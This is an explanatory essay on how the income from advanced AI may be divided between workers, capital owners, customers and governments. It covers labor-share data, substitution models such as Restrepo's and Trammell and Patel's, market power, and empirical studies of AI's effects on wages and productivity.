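# Who Will Gain from Advanced AI: Everyone, or the Owners of Capital?

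## How income from AI reaches people, and who receives it now

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that can do a large part of the work people now do for pay. Economists disagree about who will receive the extra income if such systems make economies much richer. Income is divided mainly between labor and capital. Capital here means everything productive that a person or company can own, apart from human labor. It includes machines, buildings, chips, software and patents. Many people receive income from both labor and capital. A nurse with a retirement account, for example, earns wages and also owns small shares of several hundred companies. But most households live mainly on wages, and a small minority holds most of the capital, so the split between the two strongly affects how unequal an economy is.

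In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren", the British economist John Maynard Keynes wrote of "technological unemployment", the job losses that follow when machines save labor faster than the economy finds new uses for it. He thought it would pass, and he looked forward to a fifteen-hour working week within a century. He said little about who would own the machines. For a long time that hardly mattered, because the division of income between labor and capital barely changed. In 1939 Keynes called this stability "one of the most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics, a remark quoted in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The stability has since broken down in the United States. In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty renewed the debate about ownership by arguing that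 wealth concentrates over the generations unless wars or strong redistribution interrupt it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, generative AI (software that produces text, images and code on request) spread quickly through offices. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that more than a third of American workers had adopted it by the end of 2025, and that the average worker saw a 20% chance of losing a job to it within two years.

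### Four ways a gain can reach a person

If an insurance company pays $1 million a year for an AI system that saves it $3 million of staff time on claims, someone receives the remaining $2 million.

The income from AI may go to the staff. If each remaining clerk at an insurer now settles three times as many claims, an hour of a clerk's work is worth more, and a rival insurer will offer more for it. Wages rise when technology makes people's work more valuable and employers have to compete for workers. The same AI system can also push wages down, because once it can do the whole job, no one will pay a person more than the system's price to do it.

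If the company keeps the saving, the money goes to its shareholders as dividends or a higher share price. Shareholders of the AI developer and the chipmaker also gain. Part of what they receive repays the cost of building the system. Part may be economic rent, which is income from controlling something scarce, beyond what was needed to get it produced. A developer whose model is better than any competitor's earns rent until a competitor matches it.

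Competition can pass the gains from AI on to customers through lower prices. Once every insurer has bought the same system, they undercut one another until policyholders receive much of the saving. Their pay has not changed, but their money buys more. Lower prices have mattered a great deal in the past. Trammell notes that most of the growth the railroad made possible went to the people who bought and sold the goods it carried, not to its owners or engineers. Lower prices help even people who neither work nor own anything, but only in proportion to what they can spend on the things that get cheaper.

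Governments can redistribute market income by taxing profits, wages or purchases and spending the money on pensions, benefits, schools and hospitals. Legislatures, not the technology, decide whether to do this and how much to redistribute.

### The share and the level

The labor share is the part of total income that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. The rest is the capital share. Either can move one way while the sums of money behind it move the other, as in an invented economy whose output grows fivefold while its labor share falls by two-thirds:

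| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 500 |
| Labor share | 60% | 20% |
| Total wages | 60 | 100 |
| Capital income | 40 | 400 |

In this table, workers' total income rises by two-thirds, while owners' income rises tenfold and accounts for 360 of the 400 units of new income. The same figures can support an optimistic or a pessimistic reading. In general, total wages fall only if the labor share shrinks by a larger factor than output grows. Here the share drops to a third of its old level, so output must triple for workers to break even.

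American experience since the 1980s fits the milder version of this pattern. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* sets the long fall in the labor share beside the income of the median household, which rose 39% after inflation between 1984 and 2024. For a more violent version there is a model by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In their extreme scenario AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year and the labor share falls from 60% to 45%. Total pay survives a fall of that size if output meanwhile grows by a third. But a total says nothing about any one worker, and in the same scenario nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. (In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a point to growth and barely touches unemployment.)

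How income is split between capital and labor depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labor. It is the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. Economists call capital and labor gross substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1. Delivery vans and drivers, for example, are complements. A firm with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh van, so as vans multiply, each one earns less and firms will pay more for drivers, who are now scarce. Self-driving vans don't need drivers, so each can keep earning as their number grows.

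The threshold is 1 because at that elasticity, the fall in capital's relative return offsets the increase in its quantity, so the shares don't change. If capital per worker rises by 10% and the elasticity is 0.5, the return on a unit of capital has to fall by about 20% relative to wages before firms will use all of it. Capital's total income then falls by roughly 10% relative to labor's. If the elasticity is 2, the relative return falls by only about 5%, and capital's total income rises by about 5% relative to labor's. The ratio of capital income to labor income changes by (1 − 1/σ) times the percentage change in capital per worker, where σ is the elasticity.

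All this assumes that firms pay labor and capital roughly what each adds to output. A company with few competitors doesn't have to do this, so the labor share can also fall because of market power, without any change in technology. The standard view, which Trammell accepts, is that the elasticity has been below 1 in the past. Whether AI will push it above 1 is one of the main disputes.

### The American labor share

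The usual official measure of labor's share covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of American GDP. It stood at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was down from about 53.4% in the second quarter, going by the index numbers in the November edition. The September edition had put the second quarter at 52.8%, also a record low at the time, but an annual revision of the national accounts then raised that figure. Another revision is due on December 8, so the decimals may change again.

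The long decline in labor's share is much larger than any revision. *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026) gives average shares of 62.4% for the 1980s, 61.7% for the 1990s and 55.5% since the start of 2020, so nearly all of the fall came after the turn of the century. Axios lists the common explanations: factory robots, weaker private-sector unions, and foreign outsourcing that gives employers more leverage over pay. Scheid also reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the fall since the pandemic happened within industries across the economy, much as in earlier recessions.

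In an interview for *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains behind the widening gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, restraint in hiring after the pandemic, and capital spending. He still sees no reason for labor's share to stop falling at 50%. There is a more hopeful precedent in the 1990s, when a handful of companies took the early gains from computing but wages rose after cheap software spread through the economy, though AI may not follow the same timetable.

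The economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, also dates the decline to well before AI, but he expects AI to speed it up even if it replaces no workers. Data centers use vast amounts of capital and employ very few people. When they draw investment away from housing and factories, which employ many more, demand for labor falls and wages grow more slowly than they otherwise would.

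Some of the latest dip in the labor share may come from how it is measured. The Bureau counts taxes on production and imports as part of output, although neither workers nor owners receive that money, so a jump in customs duties lowers the measured labor share by itself. Analysts at the data firm Haver Analytics removed those taxes and saw no effect of AI on the division of income through the first quarter of 2026. It seems that the labor share is low and was falling anyway, and that AI's contribution is so far too small or too recent to see in the total.

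### Who owns the capital

A falling labor share would matter less if everyone owned an equal amount of capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell gives an American Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Fortune (2026) reported from Federal Reserve data that the top 1% held 31.7% of the country's wealth in the third quarter of 2025, about as much as the bottom 90% combined.

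Company shares are even more concentrated than wealth overall, and they are the form of wealth with the most direct claim on AI profits. In 2023, the wealthiest 1% of US households owned 54% of the public stock held by households, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the poorer half owned 1%. There is no direct estimate of the Gini coefficient for stock, but Trammell calculates 0.9 from these four groups by treating everyone within a group as equal. The true figure is probably higher, because holdings within the top 1% are themselves very unequal. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock. About half of the poorer half's wealth is real estate, mostly the homes they live in, which earn nothing from improvements in software.

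If the 360 units of new capital income in the invented economy above were divided in the same proportions as today's stock ownership, the wealthiest 1% would receive 194 of them and the poorer half of the population fewer than 4.

### Who has gained in the industries most exposed to AI

National totals combine AI's effect with every other influence on the economy, so economists have looked for that effect by comparing industries or occupations that differ in how much of their work AI can do. Makridis and Johnston's study bears most directly on who gets the money. They used administrative records covering more than 95% of American employers from 2017 to 2024, and estimated each industry's exposure to AI in each state from its mix of occupations before the pandemic. The oil industry in Texas, for instance, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers from the oil industry in Oklahoma,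 so its exposure is different. They then tracked whether the more exposed combinations of state and industry diverged from the less exposed ones, after accounting for changes across each state and each industry as a whole.

By 2024, one standard deviation more exposure to AI (a typical gap between a more and a less exposed sector) was associated with about 10% more output, 3.9% more employment and a 4.8% larger wage bill. To estimate how the gains were divided, Makridis and Johnston assume that wages start at 60% of output. If output then rises from 100 to 110, wages rise from 60 to about 62.9, so workers receive about 29 cents of each extra dollar. They describe the other 71 cents as profit, although it also has to cover interest and wear on equipment.

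The 29 cents is therefore calculated from a round number rather than observed. The paper also reports that the labor share falls by five percentage points, but its own figures give a drop of about three, from 60% (60 out of 100) to about 57% (62.9 out of 110). That is a drop of about 5 *percent*, which may explain the error. Because employment grew almost as fast as the wage bill, pay per worker rose by only about 1%. In the paper's separate check on census data, hourly wages rose by a similar 1.0 to 1.1%, and college graduates gained about three times as much as everyone else.

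The averages combine two types of work with different results. Employment rose by about 4%, and wages also rose, where AI assists workers who still have to exercise judgment. Where AI can do the task alone, employment did not change significantly and total wages fell slightly. The job gains came almost entirely in states where workers change employers often, which suggests that people gained more by moving to better jobs than by getting raises in their existing ones.

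The study's weak spot is timing, because the effects begin in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Makridis and Johnston attribute them to earlier tools such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. But the occupations that score high on AI exposure are largely desk jobs, which were also the easiest to do from home during the pandemic. The shift to remote work may explain some of the effects they attribute to AI.

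Other researchers get different answers on wages. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the asset manager Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations by how much people actually use AI in them. They found real wage growth down 6.7% after 2023 in the heavily exposed occupations, with no detectable change in employment. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to official records and found precisely zero effect on earnings and hours, even though most employers in exposed occupations had adopted the tools. Makridis and Johnston reply that collective agreements cover about 82% of Danish workers, against 12% of Americans, which slows any change in pay, and that comparing users with non-users misses the new firms and jobs that appear around them. This is a fair point about Denmark, but it doesn't explain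 why the two American results differ. Neither American study finds workers receiving a proportionate share of the gain.

Makridis and Johnston leave open whether that will last. Firms may be collecting rents that competition will soon erode, or AI may have permanently changed how income is divided. Trammell and Patel are among those who think the owners of capital will take most of the gains, because they expect machines to become full substitutes for labor and nearly all income to go to the machines' owners. Others expect competition and new kinds of work to spread the gains to everyone through lower prices and higher wages, though the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson dispute the reading of history behind this view. A third group thinks who gains will depend mainly on government choices about taxes, transfers and public ownership, and little on the technology itself.

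## The view that owners will take most of the gains

The main argument for this view is that AI will let capital earn income without labor. Economists usually examine it with a production function, a formula for how much an economy produces from its capital K and labor L. The standard one here has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), written σ:

Y = [a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

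K and L both start at 1, so a is capital's starting share of income. If firms pay for each unit of labor and capital what it adds to output, the ratio of capital income to labor income is a/(1−a) times (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ).

Suppose capital starts with 40% of income, the workforce stays the same size and the capital stock grows tenfold. At an elasticity of 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio of capital income to labor income is multiplied by the square root of ten. It rises from 0.67 to 2.1, and capital ends with about 68% of income. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to a tenth of its old value and capital ends with about 6%.

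| Elasticity | Output | Final capital share | Wages | Total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +56% | 6% | +144% | −76% |
| 1 | +151% | 40% | +151% | +151% |
| 2 | +248% | 68% | +86% | +490% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | +360% | 87% | no change | +900% |

At 0.5, owners as a group would have earned more if they had never built the extra machines. Trammell and Patel compare them to the owners of oases in a desert, who each gain by digging another well but together make the price of water collapse. At 2, machines stay useful as they multiply. Output grows more than four times as much as at 0.5, but workers gain less. More capital by itself never lowers wages in this formula. For wages to fall, AI also has to take over tasks that people do now, which means a rise in a.

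The historical evidence favors the top of the table. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not substitute easily for labor, at least in the United States. They add that inventors mostly try to save labor, which makes sense only if labor limits production. Their forecast therefore depends on full automation, a state in which machines can do every economically valuable task without people, rather than on past data. Some people may still prefer human athletes or actors, but Trammell and Patel think this would preserve labor's share of income only if customers quickly shifted their spending toward the human version as the machine version got cheaper.

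### Wages when compute can do every job

Restrepo (2025) gives the most detailed account of such an economy in *We Won't be Missed*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute, the computing power that AI systems run on. He also assumes that total compute grows without limit.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, moving goods and advancing science. The economy can grow indefinitely without any increase in supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

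If only people produced energy while AI did everything else, energy output would grow no faster than the workforce. The shortage would hold back the rest of the economy and make energy so expensive that someone would use compute to produce it. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, so AI eventually works in all of them. Comparative advantage (being the one who gives up least of other output by doing a task) does not reserve any of them for people. In Restrepo's model, people trade with computers as a small country trades with an enormous one. The enormous country may make both goods, and its costs then set the prices.

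From then on, a worker can earn no more than the price of the compute that could replace them. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because hiring an accountant whose replacement would cost $40,000 a year frees $40,000 worth of compute for other uses. People in supplementary work that isn't automated keep their jobs because they earn less than it would cost to replace them, but their pay stops rising with the economy.

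The labor share therefore shrinks even if no one takes a pay cut. Suppose it would take 100 units of compute to replace everyone's work. When the economy has 100 units, workers receive at most half of all income. With wages unchanged, they receive at most 10% at 900 units and at most 1% at 9,900. Restrepo's result that the labor share tends to zero describes the end of this process, which may be a long way off. He estimates the world's present computing capacity at 10^21 operations per second and a human brain's at between 10^15 and 10^18. On those figures, compute would have to grow between 8,000-fold and 8-million-fold to match eight billion brains, which would take 13 to 23 years if it doubled every year.

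Average wages in this model are still higher than before AI, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AI, where they could produce exactly as they did before and earn the old wage. Competitive markets already arrange production as efficiently as possible, so the move cannot raise total output, and the workers must already earn at least the old wage outside the zone. If production also needs land or energy, workers in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for them, and the guarantee fails. Restrepo answers that wages and the income from land and other scarce inputs still rise when added together, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But many people own no land, even though everyone owns their own labor.

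Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply to Restrepo that the benefit to workers is "much less assured". They object that he compares full automation with an economy that has no AI, whereas people will compare it with the partly automated economy they live in just before. His own results support the objection. When automation has to wait for new algorithms, total wages can drop suddenly, although they stay above the pre-AI level. Workers whose skills AI cannot yet copy earn a temporary premium, then lose it when AI can do every task in their trade. Construction workers may be earning such a premium now. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports that those working on data centers earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32% more than those on other projects.

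### How ownership compounds

If nearly all income comes from capital, the distribution of income follows the distribution of capital, which is already far more unequal than pay. Trammell and Patel think income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95 if, after full automation, everyone saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no sudden losses. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

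People who hold this view expect wealth inequality to keep rising, because the rich save more of their income and earn more on their savings. A large fund can hire better managers and buy into deals closed to small funds. Piketty found that from 1980 to 2010 the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns. If one family's wealth grows by 6% a year and another's by 3%, the ratio between them more than quadruples in fifty years. In the past, falling returns and rising wages partly corrected this, but that correction disappears under full automation.

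Private markets could make returns still more unequal. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Trammell and Patel attribute this rise mainly to the growing importance of software and know-how, which outsiders find hard to value and firms don't want to reveal. Ordinary savers cannot use their retirement accounts to invest directly in a private AI company, but very rich investors can. New founders still displace old fortunes, but that would end once AI systems, which are themselves someone's property, start the companies instead.

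Trammell and Patel concede that AI could also narrow the gap in returns by making private firms easier to value or small savings cheaper to pool. The gap in saving is harder to close. If even a few families or trusts reinvest almost everything, wealth will concentrate over time, whatever everyone else does. Trammell and Patel see a progressive tax on capital as essentially the only remedy.

Labor's loss of value may matter even more between countries than within them. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, describe how much of East Asia grew rich by exporting goods made with cheap labor and then moving on to more complex products. If machines can make textiles for less than the poorest worker, a country that depends on exporting them receives less for each shipment and can import less food. The country as a whole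 can end up poorer even as the world gets richer. A government can tax the winners at home to compensate the losers, but no authority can do so across borders. Trammell and Patel conclude that in the long run, countries' relative incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with.

That conclusion holds only once machines can replace workers throughout the economy. Before then, in Korinek and Stiglitz's own model, more productive machines lead investors to build more of them, which can eventually raise wages everywhere. Whether wages rise depends largely on how scarce land and natural resources are. If they are scarce enough, their owners take the gain, and the same exception applies to Restrepo's guarantee. Countries such as China, which have already moved beyond cheap labor, may be among the winners.

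### Why the capital share might stop short of 100%

Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that Trammell and Patel conclude too quickly from a rise in capital's share of income that the share will reach 100%. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, labor's share reaches zero only if capital grows forever relative to labor. Investors will keep adding capital only while the return covers the value their machines lose each year plus the 3 to 5% a year needed to persuade people to save instead of spend.

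In the CES economy with an elasticity of 2, the labor share falls toward zero only if the return on capital stays above what investors require. As capital accumulates, the return falls toward 40% of its starting level but never below. Suppose the return starts at 15% a year and investors require 8%. The floor is then 6%, so they eventually stop adding capital. By then the capital stock has grown about twentyfold, capital takes 75% of income, and wages are 2.4 times their starting level. If AI made capital productive enough for the return to start at 25%, the floor would be 10%, so investors would keep adding capital and the labor share would fall toward zero.

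Albrecht thinks AI will raise the return investors require as well as the return capital earns. Rapid progress makes last year's chips obsolete, and he finds a loss of value of 30% a year plausible for the most advanced hardware. Investors also need 3% a year for waiting, so capital would have to return more than 33% a year forever. This is a strong objection to the idea that easy substitution alone takes the labor share to zero, but a weaker one to the prediction of a large rise in the capital share, which Albrecht himself finds plausible. But last year's chip loses value because the same money now buys a better one, so useful capital can keep growing even if spending on it doesn't. Albrecht allows for cheaper investment only up to a fixed limit, and if chips keep improving beyond it, the labor share can go on falling.

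Physical work may take longer to automate than office work. Computers can do mathematics more easily than they can fold laundry, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this pattern to Restrepo's framework by assuming that physical tasks require ten million times as much compute as mental ones. In the paper's example, AI takes over the mental half of the economy after about 12 years. The labor share stays near 50% until there is enough compute to automate the physical half, after 92 years, and then falls to zero. It stays above zero permanently only if some essential physical task is impossible to automate or the supply of compute stops growing.

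Bara's dates are too sensitive to his assumptions to be read as forecasts. He assumes that compute grows by about 22% a year, but if it doubled every year, the 92 years would shrink to 27. His starting figure for the world's compute also appears to be a per-second estimate entered as a yearly total. The general point about cost has better support. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. For many of those tasks, hiring people would remain cheaper than automation for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. High costs of this kind delay the fall in the labor share, and a delay of several decades may be all that matters to someone now in mid-career.

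### Market power, with or without lords

Owners could also take most of the gains if AI gives a few firms more power over prices. The best-known evidence that this has happened before comes from *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020). In its model, a firm's labor share is the share labor would receive if the firm sold at cost, divided by the firm's markup, which is the ratio of price to the cost of one more unit. Suppose labor would receive 60% at cost in each of two firms. The firm that sells at cost pays labor 60%, and the firm that charges 25% more than cost pays labor 48%. If the second firm grows from half of the industry to 80%, the industry's labor share falls from 54% to about 50%, although neither firm's own labor share has changed.

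Autor and colleagues looked for this pattern in American census records for six large sectors from 1982 to 2012. Sales had become concentrated in fewer firms in most industries, and the labor share had fallen furthest where concentration rose most. Most of the fall came from sales moving toward firms with low labor shares, and little came from a decline at the average firm. Cheap machines replacing workers everywhere at once would not easily explain this.

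Economists still disagree about why the leading firms grew. Autor and colleagues doubt that weak antitrust enforcement is the main reason, because Europe shows similar trends under stricter authorities and because productivity grew faster in the industries that were concentrating. They think competition increasingly rewards the best firm. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest calling these firms "super monopolies" instead of "superstars". They expect AI to strengthen market power because software costs a great deal to create and almost nothing to copy, and because a firm with many users collects data that its rivals lack. Both accounts can be true, since a firm can win a market by being better and then keep it because it is hard to challenge. In either case, customers and workers gain less than they would if rivals could catch up.

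Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, thinks the change is so large that capitalism is no longer the right word. In *Welcome to Technofeudalism* (2024), an excerpt from his book on the subject, he argues that the owners of digital platforms now extract rent much as feudal lords did. In an interview with WIRED, *Welcome to the age of technofeudalism* (2024), he describes Amazon and Airbnb as fiefdoms and gives the 30% that Apple can take from app makers as an example of rent. He calls ordinary manufacturers "vassal capitalists" (quoted in Pollard's *Review of Technofeudalism*, 2023) because they depend on the platforms to reach their customers.

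The term "feudalism" draws attention to a conflict among owners that the idea of monopoly already covers. The owner of a small factory that sells through Amazon has capital too, and may lose from the same change that enriches Amazon's shareholders. Economists can describe this as a monopolist charging other firms for something they need. The charge moves income from one owner to another, so it doesn't raise the total capital share unless workers or customers also bear some of the cost.

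The historical comparison is weak as well. *Cory Doctorow reviews my TECHNOFEUDALISM for truthdig* (Doctorow, 2023) quotes Varoufakis's definition of rent as income that "flows from privileged access to things in fixed supply". Land fits this definition, but companies built the platforms by investing, and a rival can build another, though the cost may be enormous. Feudal lords could also use force against a peasant who refused to pay, whereas a seller who leaves Amazon only loses customers. Calling the platforms monopolies explains the same income with fewer claims about history, and raises the practical questions of how high the markup is and what keeps rivals out.

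The clearest current example is the chip designer Nvidia. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in net income on revenue of $115.8 billion, both about double the figures from a year earlier. Of every $100 that customers paid, about $25 covered production costs, $8 covered research and other operating expenses, and the remaining $67 was operating profit. Some of that profit rewards years of risky research, and some is rent, which would disappear if rivals sold equally good chips. There is no sign of that happening yet, as the gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 73.4% to 74.8% over the year.

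Nvidia doesn't fit Varoufakis's feudal account well. It mostly sells a product instead of charging for access to a marketplace, and the large cloud companies, which would be the lords in that account, are among its biggest customers. Its profits fit the ordinary account of a supplier with few close rivals. Companies that sell access to AI models are more exposed to competition, because their customers can already download capable alternatives for free.

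## The view that markets will spread the gains, and Acemoglu and Johnson's reply

People who expect markets to spread the gains from AI usually argue that workers will keep earning, because there will always be some work that it would be wasteful to give to machines. They also argue that those earnings will buy more, because companies that compete for customers have to cut prices. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson accept that technology has made most people richer in the long run, but reply that this took much longer than optimists remember and that workers had to fight for their share.

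### Work for people when machines are better at everything

The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, makes the first claim without assuming that people will stay better than AI at anything. Every task an AI system does uses compute, which is limited at any one time. The owners of that compute will use it where it earns the most, which leaves other work for people.

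Suppose that in one hour a unit of compute can write 100 legal briefs or teach 10 lessons, while a person can write one brief or teach one lesson. The compute is better at both, but it gives up ten briefs for each lesson it teaches, while the person gives up only one. If the person takes over a lesson from the compute, the person writes one fewer brief and the compute writes ten more. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in teaching and should teach.

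The same figures limit what the person can earn. A school that rents the compute gets ten lessons an hour, so it won't pay a person more for one lesson than a tenth of the hourly rent. If the rent is $1,000, the teacher can earn up to $100 an hour. If the rent falls to $20, the most they can earn is $2. Teaching is still the best use of their time, because writing briefs would now pay 20 cents. Restrepo's model has the same ceiling on wages. Comparative advantage secures work for people, but not a wage they can live on. It also doesn't secure enough jobs for everyone who wants one. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares people with horses, which still have work in entertainment but are far fewer than before the car.

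Smith answers that the rent won't collapse, because as AI makes society richer, people will spend more on whatever AI does best, and this will keep compute expensive. That may happen, but the rent also depends on how fast companies build more compute. Even if the rent stays constant, better software can lower the ceiling on the teacher's pay. If the same compute could teach 500 lessons an hour and rented for $1,000 an hour, the teacher could earn no more than $2 a lesson.

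When Smith reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, he stressed that he had called well-paid jobs possible, not certain. His argument works only if AI is limited by something that does not also limit people. Compute is such a limit, but data centers also use energy and land, which people need. If AI's owners bid up the price of both, ordinary people may be unable to afford fuel or food. Smith therefore favors some legal limit on how much energy and land data centers can use, although he thinks the rising cost of chip factories may keep compute scarce anyway.

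Smith has other worries about the transition. A few owners could become extremely rich while everyone else gets a small raise, and comparative advantage could shift faster than people can retrain. If AI took over medicine for ten years and then moved to something more valuable, there might be no medical schools left to train human doctors. Smith also accepts a result from a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages drop suddenly, though not to zero, once machines can do the last task that needed people.

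### Higher wages from a smaller share

Workers might gain from automation even as their share of income shrinks, if output grows enough to make up for it. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that the labor share that maximizes the average wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, further automation raises the average wage.

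They estimate that the share is above that level in all twelve rich countries they studied. They find that in the United States, a 1% fall in the labor share raises the average wage by 2.4%, and that the falling share produced about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

The proof assumes competitive markets and an economy in which doubling both capital and labor doubles output. It also assumes that the labor share falls because of better technology or more capital. If it falls because firms have gained market power, workers lose without an offsetting gain. Autor's own earlier research on superstar firms suggests that this last assumption often fails. Even if the average wage rises, wages can fall in some industries.

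The paper's estimates are weaker than its proof. They come from a formula that uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so the result depends on the unit of measurement. In the formula, a 1% fall in the American labor share raises wages by 2.4% if capital is measured in dollars, but lowers them by about 2% if it is measured in thousands of dollars. A real effect can't depend on the choice of unit. The paper shows that a falling labor share can raise wages, but not that it has done so or will.

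### Cheaper goods

In a 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, Marc Andreessen argues that whoever owns a new technology earns the most by selling it to as many people as possible, and so has a reason to lower its price. Tesla, for example, began with an expensive sports car and used the money to develop cheaper models. Andreessen expects AI companies to compete in the same way until their customers capture most of the value. In a later post, quoted by Landymore in Futurism, he adds that AI could make wages crash only if it became so productive that prices crashed too. Such a fall in prices is plausible for software and advice, but much less so for housing, because the supply of land in a city doesn't grow when AI improves.

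The best evidence for Andreessen's view comes from Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), which compares profit margins with productivity growth in American business from 1948 to 2001. If innovators kept most of the value of their inventions, profits should have risen sharply whenever productivity grew quickly, but they rose only a little. Nordhaus estimates that innovators captured about 7% of the gain in the first year, and he assumes that imitation then eroded their profits by 20% a year. Over an innovation's whole life, they kept about 2.2% of its value, and none of his estimates of this lifetime share exceeds 3.3%. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices.

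That 2% counts only profit above a normal return on investment. An owner who earns an ordinary 8% on new machines adds nothing to it. If AI leads companies to build far more machines, ordinary returns could make up most of the economy's income even if innovators still kept only 2% of the value they created. Nordhaus's estimate is good evidence against lasting monopoly profits for inventors, but not against the argument that capital will replace labor.

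Competition among AI developers has been strong so far, partly because anyone can download and run open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight model as of December 3, 2026 with publicly available closed models. A closed model had first reached the same score 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, the lag was 177 days. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months, although Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer one in cybersecurity. A developer that charges far more than its costs therefore has only a few months before customers can get the same quality elsewhere.

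Prices have fallen accordingly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the lowest price for AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months. Prices may not keep falling. In August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek more than doubled what it charges for its models' output, the first list-price increase for an open model.

A free model still needs chips to run on, and chipmakers face much weaker competition. The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, note that a company can switch AI providers by changing a setting, but it can't easily find another source of advanced chips. AI used 9% of the output of one of the most advanced production lines at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2025, and a forecast they cite puts the share at 90% in 2027. They expect TSMC, Nvidia and the three main memory makers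 to collect much of the rent. They think the other winners will be companies that reorganize their work around AI. Households gain from that only if those companies have to compete on price.

Nordhaus's estimate may not apply to AI for two more reasons. First, earlier inventors had to sell their inventions because they couldn't run every business that might use them. A company whose AI could do any job might earn more by keeping its best model and competing with its own customers. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached today's scores earlier with private models. Second, people paid for the cheaper goods of the twentieth century mostly out of wages, which AI might take away.

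### Whether AI narrows the gap between workers

Markets would spread the gains more evenly if AI helped less skilled workers the most. The best-known evidence that it does is a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30 to 34%, and the most experienced gained very little. The assistant was trained on the best agents' conversations, so its suggestions spread their methods to others.

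Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea across levels of education in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant. The more educated participants outscored the less educated by 0.55 standard deviations without the assistant, but by only 0.14 with it. Among those who had used the assistant, the gap widened again to 0.20 in follow-up questions answered without it.

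An experiment in Kenya had the opposite result. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a random group of small-business owners an AI adviser and found no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) also found uneven gains. They had 179 university students spend at least nine hours studying a technical subject, some with ChatGPT and others with any resource except AI. Students who were good at questioning an AI system and checking its answers gained the most, whatever their grades, while those who were bad at it gained little or did worse. The students rated this skill themselves, so the measure may partly reflect confidence.

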